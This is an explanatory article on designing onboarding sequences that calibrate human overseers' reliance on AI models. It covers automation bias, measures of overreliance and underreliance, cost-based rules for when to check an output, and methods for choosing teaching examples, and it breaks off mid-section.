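# Designing onboarding sequences that calibrate overseers' reliance on AI models

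## What onboarding an overseer is meant to achieve

Onboarding is the stage in which people who will review an AI system's outputs get to know the system before they start reviewing in earnest. Suppose an insurer gives a new reviewer an AI model that drafts decisions on claims. She checks the first few drafts against the claim files and finds them correct. After ten correct drafts she has stopped opening the files, so she approves the eleventh even though it is wrong.

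Ten cases are too few to support her inference, though it was a natural one. A model that errs on one draft in ten will still produce ten correct drafts in a row about 35% of the time, and a model that errs on one in four will do so about 6% of the time. Even these figures assume that the eleventh claim resembles the first ten. If she began with simple car repairs and the eleventh claim was a disputed injury, she can infer very little about it from the first ten.

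The reviewer is an *overseer*, a person who reviews an AI system's outputs or actions and can accept, correct or stop them. An *onboarding sequence* is the planned set of cases, instructions and feedback that an overseer goes through before starting real work with the system. The insurer had no such plan, so the first ten claims in the queue served as the reviewer's onboarding. Drivers often learn about automation in the same way. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how people learn ad hoc what driver-assistance systems can do, sometimes from the notes to a software update, and cites studies in which drivers misused or misunderstood the systems after only a few encounters. Its example is Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and wrote in an email that he had grown so comfortable with it that he drove past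 his exits while absorbed in messages and calls.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

Over those ten drafts, the reviewer came to expect the model to be right, and she stopped opening the file. Her expectation is *trust*, an attitude defined by how far a person expects the AI to perform well. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Not opening the file is *reliance*, the behaviour of accepting the AI's output or leaving it unchecked.

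In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See describe how trust leads to reliance. Beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention turns into behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a reviewer with a long queue may approve a model's drafts with little checking even though she thinks poorly of the model. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and argue that measuring trust is not enough to tell whether people rely on the advice appropriately. Even so, *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers measure well-calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely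 the same way. For someone designing an onboarding sequence, behaviour has to come first, because a high opinion of the model does no harm if the overseer still opens the file when she should.

When an overseer should rely on the AI depends on the model's *reliability*, which is how often it is right on a stated kind of case. A model that is right on 95% of all claims may be right on 99% of car repairs and 70% of injuries, so the overall figure can mislead her about a particular claim. A *region* is a group of similar cases on which the AI's reliability is roughly uniform. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) bases its whole method on regions. In each one, the person should learn whether to use the AI's answer or ignore it. Everyone starts with some tendency to rely on the AI in some cases and not others, so the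 method treats a region as worth teaching only if the lesson would improve on that tendency.

An overseer's *mental model* is her working picture of where the AI succeeds and fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, write the simplest version as a function, m: x → {T, F}, which marks whether the person trusts the AI on each input x. They also built a game that shows the value of such a model. Players sorted objects into defective and not defective with the help of an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and working the answer out without the AI earned nothing. A player who always accepted the AI's answer could therefore expect 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object, the same as a player who never accepted it. But the AI's errors followed a pattern (it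 might fail on blue squares, for instance), and a player who knew the pattern exactly could accept only the correct answers and average 3.2 cents per object.

*Calibrated reliance* means relying on the AI where its reliability and the stakes justify it, and checking or rejecting its outputs where they do not. *Overreliance* is accepting wrong outputs, and *underreliance* is rejecting right ones. *Verification* is checking independent evidence before accepting an output, which for the insurance reviewer means opening the claim file. Verification takes time, so an overseer who checks everything loses much of the AI's benefit. A well-calibrated overseer will normally leave some outputs unchecked, so an occasional accepted error doesn't prove bad judgement. For a small claim in a region where the model almost never fails, not opening the file may be the right policy even if the output turns out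 to be wrong.

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the system's capability, and they describe two other properties of trust that bear on what onboarding should teach. *Resolution* is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and *specificity* is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the system as a whole. The reviewer could correctly estimate the model's overall accuracy at 95% and still trust it as much on injuries as on car repairs. Her trust would then be right on average but of little use on the claims that matter.

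### Automation bias in a simulated cockpit

People who know that a system is fallible, and have the means to check it, don't always do so. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is following an aid's wrong recommendation, as the insurance reviewer did. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. The reviewer would have made this error if the model's job had been to flag suspicious claims and she had missed a fraudulent one because the model didn't flag it.

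The classic demonstration is an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Skitka details the set-up in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research programme. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone. Half had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response, while the other half had only the instruments.

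The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events, and on another six it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. The experimenters had told the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The students could therefore check the aid by glancing at another part of the same screen.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
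|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid gave no prompt | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none to follow |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The first row is the clearest result. Neither group received a prompt on those six events, yet the aided students missed about 41% of them and the unaided students 3%. Skitka counted any button press, right or wrong, as noticing, so the missed events are ones that students overlooked altogether. The aided students' commission error rate, which measures how often they followed the aid against instruments they knew to be accurate, was 65%. The unaided group had no wrong directives to follow, so this rate can't be used to work out how much worse the aided students did than they would have done alone.

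The aided group still did better overall, gaining about eleven correct responses on the ordinary events and losing about six on the twelve where the aid failed. Taking the aid away would therefore have lowered these students' total scores. As a rough estimate, students with calibrated reliance would have matched the aided group on the 88 ordinary events and the unaided group on the other twelve, scoring about 95 out of 100.

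Asked afterwards, the aided students estimated on average that the aid had announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directives were correct. The true figure was 94% for both. Although these answers suggest that the students trusted the aid too little, their behaviour on its twelve failures suggests that they relied on it too much. Students who thought the aid had given more wrong directives still tended to make fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka summarises this relation the other way round, but the correlations in her own table do not support that.

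Pilots also appear to rely too much on automated alerts, though one might expect professionals to take more care than students working for course credit, who have little to lose. Aviation Today, a trade publication, reported on simulated flights in which an alerting system gave a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, yet they later answered on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

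Both experiments used automation that is simple by present standards, but the problem persists with AI. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies of the bias in work with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome. So a designer can't assume the 41% or the 65% will hold for insurance claims or computer code. The experiment does show that the two errors can be frequent even when people have been warned and can check easily.

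### What the designer controls

Regulators already ask for some preparation of overseers. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers understand the systems' capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, is more specific. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a voluntary self-assessment, includes mandatory onboarding training on a system's limits, exercises built on known failure cases, and material on automation bias. It doesn't specify which failures to use, how many, or where to put them.

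A designer decides which cases the overseer sees, in what order, with what instructions and with what feedback. For the insurance reviewer, the designer could put a wrongly drafted injury claim among the practice cases, place it third instead of eleventh, tell her to open the file on every injury claim, and show her the correct decision after each of her own.

The choice of cases is easy to confuse with their order, because every failure in a sequence also has a position in it. Suppose a reviewer sees twenty of a model's drafts, eighteen correct and two wrong. Replacing a correct draft with one that mishandles an injury claim gives her new evidence that the model fails on injuries. Moving that draft from eighteenth place to third changes only when she gets this evidence, since she still sees the same twenty drafts by the end.

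A reviewer might start by regarding every level of reliability as equally likely and treating the model's drafts as independent trials of a system that does not change. After she sees k correct drafts out of n, her estimate of the probability that the next one will be correct should be (k + 1)/(n + 2). The order of the correct and incorrect drafts does not affect this estimate. If eighteen of twenty drafts are correct, it is 19/22, or 86%. If seventeen are correct, it is 18/22, or 82%.

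Real people may not reason like this. A *primacy effect* occurs when early cases weigh more in a judgement than their number warrants, and a *recency effect* occurs when the latest cases do. If early cases dominate, a failure lowers later reliance most when it comes near the start, but if late cases dominate, it does so when it comes near the end. Whether lowering reliance is desirable depends on whether these overseers would otherwise accept too much or too little.

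The selection of cases and their order cannot always be treated separately. When overseers learn about errors only by looking for them, moving a failure can change what evidence they collect as well as when they collect it. The reviewer in the opening example had stopped checking by the eleventh case, so she never found out about the failure there. She would have caught it if it had come second. Giving the correct answer after every case removes this problem, which is one reason to decide on the feedback before drawing conclusions about order. Order would also matter if the system changed during the sequence, because the latest cases would then deserve extra weight.

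If one group of trainees sees a failure at the start and another sees no failure, the experiment tests the selection of cases rather than their order. A test of order has to give both groups the same cases, instructions and feedback, and vary only the arrangement. Skitka's experiment provides no evidence about order, because she spread her trials over twelve different orders to keep order from affecting the result. Studies of order should measure whether rearranging the same cases makes what overseers later accept and check better match the system's actual reliability, whether any such effect lasts into real work, and whether it is large enough to matter compared with the choice of cases.

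## Setting a target for reliance and measuring it

An overseer's acceptance rate can match the AI's accuracy even if the overseer can't tell a right output from a wrong one. Accepting 80% of outputs when the AI is right on 80% of cases is therefore not enough to show that reliance matches reliability.

Suppose three trainees review the same 100 test cases. The AI is right on 80 of them and wrong on 20. Trainee A accepts 76 of the right outputs and 14 of the wrong ones, Trainee B accepts 68 and 4, and Trainee C accepts 64 and 16.

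| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs accepted, of 100 | 90 | 72 | 80 |
| Overreliance: wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 14 (70%) | 4 (20%) | 16 (80%) |
| Underreliance: right outputs rejected, of 80 | 4 (5%) | 12 (15%) | 16 (20%) |
| Correct final decisions, if each case is a yes-or-no question | 82 | 84 | 68 |

C meets the target exactly, but she accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate, so she could have expected the same result from accepting four outputs in five at random. She would have done better by accepting every output, which would have given her 80 correct decisions.

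Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out the general case for yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting a wrong output always gives the right answer. If the AI's accuracy is q, and a person accepts a share a of its outputs without being able to tell which are right, her expected accuracy is aq + (1 − a)(1 − q). For C this is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. As long as the AI does better than chance, her expected accuracy rises as she accepts more outputs, but it never exceeds the AI's.

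The acceptance rate alone is a poor guide to how well she reviews, although the target looks sensible because a perfect reviewer would also accept exactly 80 outputs. By the formulas of Schoeffer and colleagues, someone who accepts 80% of the outputs of an AI that is 80% accurate can have any final accuracy from 60% to 100%.

Final accuracy is a better guide, but A and B differ by only two correct decisions, and accuracy doesn't show that A mostly errs by accepting wrong outputs and B by rejecting right ones. Suppose the insurer needs 50 minutes to fix an accepted error and 10 minutes to redo the work after a needless rejection. A's errors then take 740 minutes and B's take 320. A's errors would take less time than B's only if a needless rejection took more than 62.5 minutes. A target for reliance therefore has to account for how serious each kind of error is.

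### When a check is worth its cost

The three trainees could only accept or reject, but a real overseer can also check. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss from accepting a wrong output, and c the cost of checking. If she accepts without checking, her expected loss is pL. If she checks, she pays c and still misses an error with probability p(1 − d), so her expected cost is c + p(1 − d)L. Checking is the cheaper option when

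c + p(1 − d)L < pL, which simplifies to p × d × L > c.

With L = 50 minutes, d = 0.8 and c = 4 minutes, the threshold is p = 4/(0.8 × 50) = 0.10, so the reviewer should open the claim file whenever the chance of an error is above one in ten.

The result depends on which p she uses. The model in the earlier example was right on 95% of all claims, 99% of car repairs and 70% of injuries. At the overall error rate of 5%, a check takes 4 minutes and saves an expected 2, so she should never check. But a check saves an expected 12 minutes on an injury claim and less than half a minute on a car repair. If these are the only two kinds of claim, about 14 in every 100 are injuries. Checks and uncaught errors together then take about 250 minutes per 100 claims if she checks nothing, 450 if she checks everything, and 140 if she checks only the injuries. The designer can therefore set a separate target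 for each region, with overseers opening the file on injury claims and approving car repairs without opening it.

If the reviewer only skims the file and finds 40% of errors, the threshold doubles to 0.20. If a wrong approval wastes 500 minutes instead of 50, the threshold falls to 0.01. The rule assumes that a check never leads her to reject a right output, and that L already allows for the time needed to repair an error she finds. It also treats each case in isolation, which undervalues checks made during onboarding. A trainee who opens a file learns how reliable the model is on that kind of claim, which can improve many later decisions, so early checks may be worthwhile even below the threshold.

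People appear to do some of this weighing already. Raees and Papangelis report that people over-rely less when a right answer matters a lot to them, such as when they want to avoid sending their boss an unprofessional email, than when judging the sentiment of a tweet. Trainees may therefore check less in practice exercises than at work if their mistakes have no consequences for them.

A trainee who rightly leaves car repairs unchecked may still have an overreliance rate above zero on them, because the checking rule is a standard for the trainee's strategy and the rate measures outcomes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) takes up this distinction between strategy and outcomes from Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld.

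### Measures of reliance and what they miss

Overreliance and underreliance rates are the simplest measures, since an experimenter needs only the AI's output, the final decision and the correct answer. They don't show whether the AI influenced the decision. If a trainee accepts a correct output, she may have recognised good advice, or she may have already reached the same answer.

To separate these, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask for the person's answer before she sees the AI's. They then calculate two proportions:

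- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases in which her first answer was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which she switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases in which her first answer was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which she kept the right answer.

Trainee B's figures could look quite different on these measures. Suppose her own first answer agreed with the AI on 60 of the 80 right outputs, and she accepted all 60. She then accepted only 8 of the 20 right outputs that contradicted her, which gives a relative AI reliance of 40%. Suppose also that she had made the same mistake herself in the four wrong outputs she accepted. Her relative self-reliance is then 16 out of 16, or 100%, because she never gave up a right answer for a wrong one from the AI. Her main weakness is that she often keeps her own wrong answer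 when the AI is right, which is hard to see from her underreliance rate of 15%.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The experimenters chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. People who saw only the AI's verdict had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. For a group who also saw the words that had influenced the AI, the figures were 39% and 69%. Only the rise in relative AI reliance was statistically significant (p = 0.05). The explanations helped people take good advice but had no clear effect on how well they resisted bad advice, which an overall acceptance rate could not have shown.

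Asking for a first answer changes the task. A person who has committed to an answer may over-rely on the model less, but she may also cling to her answer. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that such clinging may explain the low relative AI reliance in their experiment. Many overseers never form an independent answer at work. The insurance reviewer sees the model's draft as soon as she opens the claim, so a test that makes her decide first measures her under better conditions than she has at work.

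The two proportions also leave out every case in which the AI agrees with the person's first answer. For an overseer, these include some of the most dangerous cases, where she and the AI make the same mistake and only the file could correct them. Agreement can itself do harm. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who worked in teams with pairs of AI systems. Across 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer after giving their own, the teams rarely failed to take a right answer when one was offered. But the rate of this underreliance rose to 64.5% when one of the two AIs confirmed a team's wrong answer.

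In another part of the game, Gor and colleagues measured how well teams decided whether to let an AI answer on its own or mute it, before the teams knew what it would say. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but 73% of the decisions to mute came later than would have been ideal with perfect foresight. Someone who oversees an AI that acts without waiting for approval makes this kind of decision, and a score based on which drafts she accepts or rejects would provide little evidence of how well she makes it.

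#### Separating how often from when

Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the share of cases in which she goes with the AI, out of those where her own answer differs from the AI's. They compare her average payoff, B, with two benchmarks. R is the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best choice between the two answers in every case, given the information displayed. Rᵐ is the best payoff this ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did. R − Rᵐ is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Rᵐ − B is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. They divide both losses by the most that combining the person and the AI could add to the payoff of the better of the two alone, which puts different experiments on one scale.

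A simplified version works for the three trainees. Each correct decision earns one point, and the ideal reviewer knows every right answer, so R is 100. The last row of the table gives a signal-detection measure.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score possible at her acceptance rate | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| Points lost by accepting too often or too seldom | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Points lost by accepting the wrong cases | 8 | 8 | 32 |
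| Sensitivity | 1.12 | 1.88 | 0 |

All 32 points that C loses come from which cases she accepts the AI's advice on, not from how often she accepts it. Real experiments can show the same pattern. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's advice, and suspected that explanations had failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI more often than the benchmark, but that this explained very little of their loss in performance. Nearly all of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a warning to trust the AI less would have recovered almost none of it. This is a reason for onboarding to teach where the AI fails before trying to raise or lower reliance overall.

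Their reanalysis of an experiment on predicting re-arrest supports the same conclusion. People who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the right level of reliance but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, because each combination of facts occurs only once. Treating the known outcomes as predictable overstates how well an ideal decision-maker could do, so Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower bound by grouping similar cases. Their ideal decision-maker uses only the information displayed, so reviewers get no credit for looking for more. The framework also doesn't distinguish between reviewers misjudging the AI and misjudging themselves.

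Signal-detection theory, which models how people pick out a signal from noise, is another way to separate the two problems. Here the signal is an AI error. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that the trainee rejects, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right outputs that she rejects. Her sensitivity is z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve. Her criterion measures how readily she rejects outputs, whether right or wrong. For B, H is 80% and F is 15%, which gives a sensitivity of 1.88. C rejects 20% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones, so her sensitivity is zero.

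The two methods give different results for A. A and B both lose eight points by accepting the wrong cases, but A's sensitivity is much lower. A rejected only ten outputs, so she had few chances to lose points by choosing badly. Sensitivity is meant to describe how well she would tell right from wrong at any rate of rejection, but this requires her impressions of right and wrong outputs to follow normal curves with equal spread. The estimate is also rough, because there are only 20 wrong outputs per trainee. Sensitivity doesn't include costs, so a designer still needs L and c to decide how readily a trainee should reject.

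#### Looking at the evidence

None of these measures would have revealed in time that the insurance reviewer had stopped opening the files. After ten correct drafts, she had accepted all ten and had a perfect score on every measure. The share of relevant evidence she inspected would have revealed the problem. To measure this share, a designer lists the documents needed to judge each output and records how many of them the overseer opens before deciding. Researchers have scored verification in a similar way in process-control experiments.

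This measure has an advantage when errors are rare. A model that is right on 95% of claims makes about five errors in 100 test cases. A trainee's overreliance rate is then based on only about five decisions, while her inspection record covers all 100. But a reviewer may open a document without reading it, or read it and still miss the error. A higher share also isn't always better, since some files should stay closed under the checking rule. The measure is most useful when broken down by region, because a designer can then see whether the trainee opens the files on injury claims and leaves those on car repairs closed.

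A test of onboarding can combine these measures with little extra work. Overreliance, underreliance and inspection by region can be measured during the ordinary task. Schemmer's two proportions require a first answer from the trainee, but asking for it only on a separate set of cases would leave the trainee's work on the rest unchanged.

### Why a trust rating cannot replace behaviour

A questionnaire takes less work than any of this, and trust ratings do help predict what people will do next. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had lay people answer science questions and doctors make diagnoses, 30 problems each, with a simulated AI. For each problem, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

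The researchers took the decisions in which the person had first disagreed with the AI and grouped them by the trust rating that preceded them. Across the groups, trust correlated with the share of decisions in which people switched to the AI's answer, at between 0.80 and 0.95. Grouping averages out most of the differences between people and problems, so ratings predict individual decisions much less well than they predict these shares.

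Trust was related to both kinds of error, in opposite directions. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Schemmer and colleagues found the same trade-off among hotel-review judges, whose relative AI reliance was higher and relative self-reliance lower when they trusted the AI more. A higher trust rating after onboarding therefore suggests that a trainee will accept more outputs, both right and wrong, but doesn't show that she has become better at telling them apart. If C rated her trust at 8 out of 10, a designer who compared this with the AI's 80% accuracy would take her for the best calibrated of the three.

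Asking about a specific belief instead of general trust doesn't solve the problem. Skitka's students underestimated how often their aid was right and still followed most of its wrong directives. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people did tasks in grammar, travel planning and answering questions about images. On each of 7,200 trials, a person saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials, the estimate did not change after the feedback.

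When estimates changed, they changed by roughly the right amount. The researchers compared them with a Bayesian benchmark similar to the (k + 1)/(n + 2) rule, except that each person could start with a different expectation and hold it more or less firmly. Across the trials they could compare, estimates changed about half as much as the benchmark (a slope of 0.49). Among only the estimates that changed, the slope was 0.95. A designer who saw only the average might conclude that trainees learn a little from every case, when most of their reported estimates don't change.

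These reports had little connection with what people did. Estimates changed on 33% of the trials where people had made the decision themselves and on 30% of those where they had used the AI's answer. Biswas and colleagues point out that a person's stated belief can change while their reliance stays the same, which calls for a different remedy from a belief that never changes. Their evidence for this is limited because they did not model how each change in belief affected the next decision. An unchanged estimate is also ambiguous, since someone may have learned a little and rounded to the same number. During onboarding, a trainee whose rating stays the same after a practice failure may therefore still have learned from it, and one whose rating changes may still not check the AI's answers.

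Trust ratings may be more useful for deciding when to intervene. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this by having the AI give reasons for its answer when a person's trust fell below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust rose above 8. In a version with a real language model, the supporting reasons cut underreliance at low trust from 65% to 44%, and the opposing reasons cut overreliance at high trust from 56% to 42%. Showing supporting reasons on every case worked less well and made the doctors less accurate. A forced ten-second pause at high trust also reduced overreliance, but a message at low trust saying the AI was "thinking" did not help.

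A trainer could use ratings the same way during practice, for instance by making a trainee pause when her trust is very high. But these interventions respond to high trust whether or not the AI deserves it, and the participants learned the right answer after every problem, which few overseers do at work. The system would also have to keep asking for ratings, because the researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from each person's recorded interactions, and none could reliably identify when it was high or low.

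## Choosing cases that show where the AI is right and wrong

The simplest way to choose practice cases is to take them at random from real work. On average, a random sample shows the AI's successes and failures in their true proportions, but a small sample often leaves out the failures that matter most.

The insurer's model is right on 99% of car repairs and 70% of injury claims, and injuries make up 14% of claims. A new reviewer who practises on ten random claims has a 22% chance of seeing no injury claims and a 65% chance of seeing no injury claims that the model got wrong. She would need about 70 random claims for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. Smaller regions are even harder to find. If a region makes up 2% of claims, she would need about 150 random claims for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case from it, whether the model got it right or wrong.

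Most of the random claims would also repeat what she already expects. If she intends to approve car repairs without opening the file, seeing the AI get a ninth one right won't change what she does. A practice case is useful if it improves her later decisions, and how much it improves them depends on what she would have done without it and how far she generalises from it. So a designer needs some account of how people learn from examples.

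### Teaching by example

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) give such an account in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* and use it to derive a way of choosing cases. An exemplar is a practice case that stands for others like it. The aim is to teach a person when to use the AI's answer and when to work out her own.

In one model of how an overseer learns from onboarding, she starts with a prior rule, such as using the AI whenever she thinks she is likely to be wrong herself. She then learns an action from each practice case and applies it to later cases that are similar enough. A practice case zᵢ covers a new case z if their similarity K(z, zᵢ) is above a cut-off γᵢ. If no practice case covers the new case, she falls back on her prior rule. If several do, she adds up the similarities behind each action and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose two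 practice cases cover a new whiplash claim. She learned to decide for herself from one, which has a similarity of 0.9, and to use the AI's draft from the other, a car repair with a similarity of 0.6. She decides the whiplash claim herself, because 0.9 is more than 0.6.

To choose practice cases, the designer needs past cases with known answers, the AI's output on each, and an estimate of how often trainees would be right on their own. Starting with no practice cases, the algorithm tries every candidate with every possible cut-off, calculates how many errors a trainee would still make across the whole set after learning that lesson, and keeps the candidate that leaves the fewest. It then repeats the search, assuming the trainee has learned that lesson. This method is called greedy because it takes the best next step without planning further ahead.

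Which practice cases help most depends on how much the trainee already relies on the model. Suppose the insurer's reviewers, working alone, are right on 90% of both injury and car-repair claims. Teaching a trainee who approves every draft to decide injury claims herself prevents 14 × (0.90 − 0.70) = 2.8 errors per 100 claims. Teaching her to use the model on car repairs prevents none, because she already does. For a sceptical trainee who decides every claim herself, the injury lesson prevents no errors and the car-repair lesson prevents 86 × (0.99 − 0.90) = 7.7 per 100 claims.

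The greedy choice is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the error reduction from the best possible set of the same size, if people learn as the model assumes and all the cases a lesson covers call for the same action. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a lesson never helps more after the trainee has learned others.

#### How much selection adds for simulated learners

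The researchers first tried the method on simulated people who learned exactly as assumed. In one test, a classifier sorted photographs into ten kinds of object. The simulated person recognised six kinds perfectly and guessed at the rest. Without teaching, the person and classifier together got 91.0% of images right. Teaching with eight cases chosen by the method raised this to 96.4%. Eight random cases raised it to 95.3%, about four-fifths as large an improvement. With 14 cases, spreading them evenly over the range of images worked as well as the greedy method.

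Random cases did well here partly because the relevant regions were large. Each kind of object made up a tenth of the images, so a few random cases would cover several kinds. Selecting cases should help more when the regions are smaller, as they would be for the insurer if the model fails on 2% of claims. Selection also matters more when there is time for only a few cases. With four, the greedy method had already reached 96.3%, compared with 94.6% for the evenly spread cases.

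Another simulation suggests which facts about trainees are worth collecting. It covered people who were more accurate than the AI but used it too much. After 30 practice cases, their gap from the best possible policy fell from 16.7 percentage points to 6.4. The final gap was only slightly larger, at 6.9 points, when the algorithm had no information about their prior rule, but most of the benefit disappeared, leaving a gap of 13.5 points, when it had none about where they were accurate on their own. For the insurer, a record of how well reviewers do without the model's draft may be more useful than a survey of what they expect from it.

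#### Half the trainees drew the right lessons

In one study, 150 workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, split into three groups of 50, answered questions about short passages from Wikipedia. The researchers sorted the questions into 11 topics, such as music and soccer, and simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

One group practised on nine cases chosen by the greedy method. After answering each case, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting examples that marked out the region, and then wrote down a lesson from it in their own words. They then took a test of 15 questions, seven of which the AI would get right. They could answer each question themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer. The second group practised on cases chosen by LIME, an older method that selects examples covering the features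 a model relies on. The third group had no practice but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

On a 0-to-100 scale of overlap with the right answer, the first group scored 58.2, the LIME group 52.9 and the untaught group 57.6. The untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers, so teaching may have helped more than the near-tie suggests. The comparison also doesn't show what teaching would add for overseers, who nearly always see the output they are judging.

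The lessons people wrote partly explain the disappointing results. Of the 50 people taught by the greedy method, 25 wrote accurate lessons, which had the form "the AI is good at music". Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow, or about the type of question instead of its topic, and the remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. In the LIME group, 14 of 50 wrote accurate lessons. In the greedy group, those who wrote accurate lessons scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest, though careful workers might have both written better lessons and answered better regardless of what they learned.

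Even the people with accurate lessons often failed to follow them. They could read their own notes beside each test question, but scored only 53.4 on the questions they handed to the AI. Because this AI was either completely right or completely wrong on each question, that score is roughly the percentage of those questions it got right. Handing over questions at random would have scored about 47. On the questions people kept, the taught group as a whole scored 67.6 and the untaught group 57.6, so the teaching seems to have helped more with when to keep a question than with when to hand it over.

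As with stated beliefs about the AI, a trainee can learn the right lesson and still not act on it, so a designer should test both whether trainees have learned the lesson and whether they act on it.

### Finding regions and describing them

One remedy for bad lessons is to write the lessons for the trainee. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues automated this with IntegrAI, the region-based method mentioned earlier, which uses a language model to describe each region it finds.

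The method begins by recording how 25 people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars, first alone and then with an AI's help. This gave the researchers 400 images with both a human answer and a record of whether the person had used the AI. They trained statistical models on these to predict what people would do on the other images, so the search for regions depended mostly on predicted behaviour. A designer who can observe only a few reviewers would have to rely on predictions too.

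Software then represents each image as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images with similar content lie close together. It looks for a neighbourhood N in which people would do better by changing their habits. Each neighbourhood has a centre, a size and a recommended action, either to use the AI or to ignore it. The objective is the total gain,

G(N) = Σ [loss under the person's present habit − loss under the recommended action],

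summed over all the cases in N. The 2.8 errors that the injury lesson saved the trusting trainee are a gain of this kind. A region must also be neither too small nor too large, enough of its cases must call for the same action, and its gain must pass a minimum. Once the software has found a region, it treats that lesson as learned and searches for the next.

In the studies, every error counted the same, but the formula can weight errors by how much harm they do, and this can change which regions are worth teaching to an overseer. Suppose one claim in 200 belongs to a type of fraud that the model misjudges half the time, and each mistake wastes 500 minutes. Fraud then produces only 0.25 errors per 100 claims, compared with 4.2 for injuries. But if each injury error wastes 50 minutes, the fraud errors waste 125 minutes per 100 claims and the injury errors 210. A search that counts errors would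 probably miss the fraud region, and the minimum region size of 1% of cases used in the researchers' own tests of the algorithm would exclude it.

#### Contrast makes a description useful

To describe a region, the method prompts a language model to write a short sentence that distinguishes 15 cases inside the region from five outside it, based on their captions. It then looks for two counterexamples, the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst, adds their captions to the prompt, and runs the model again.

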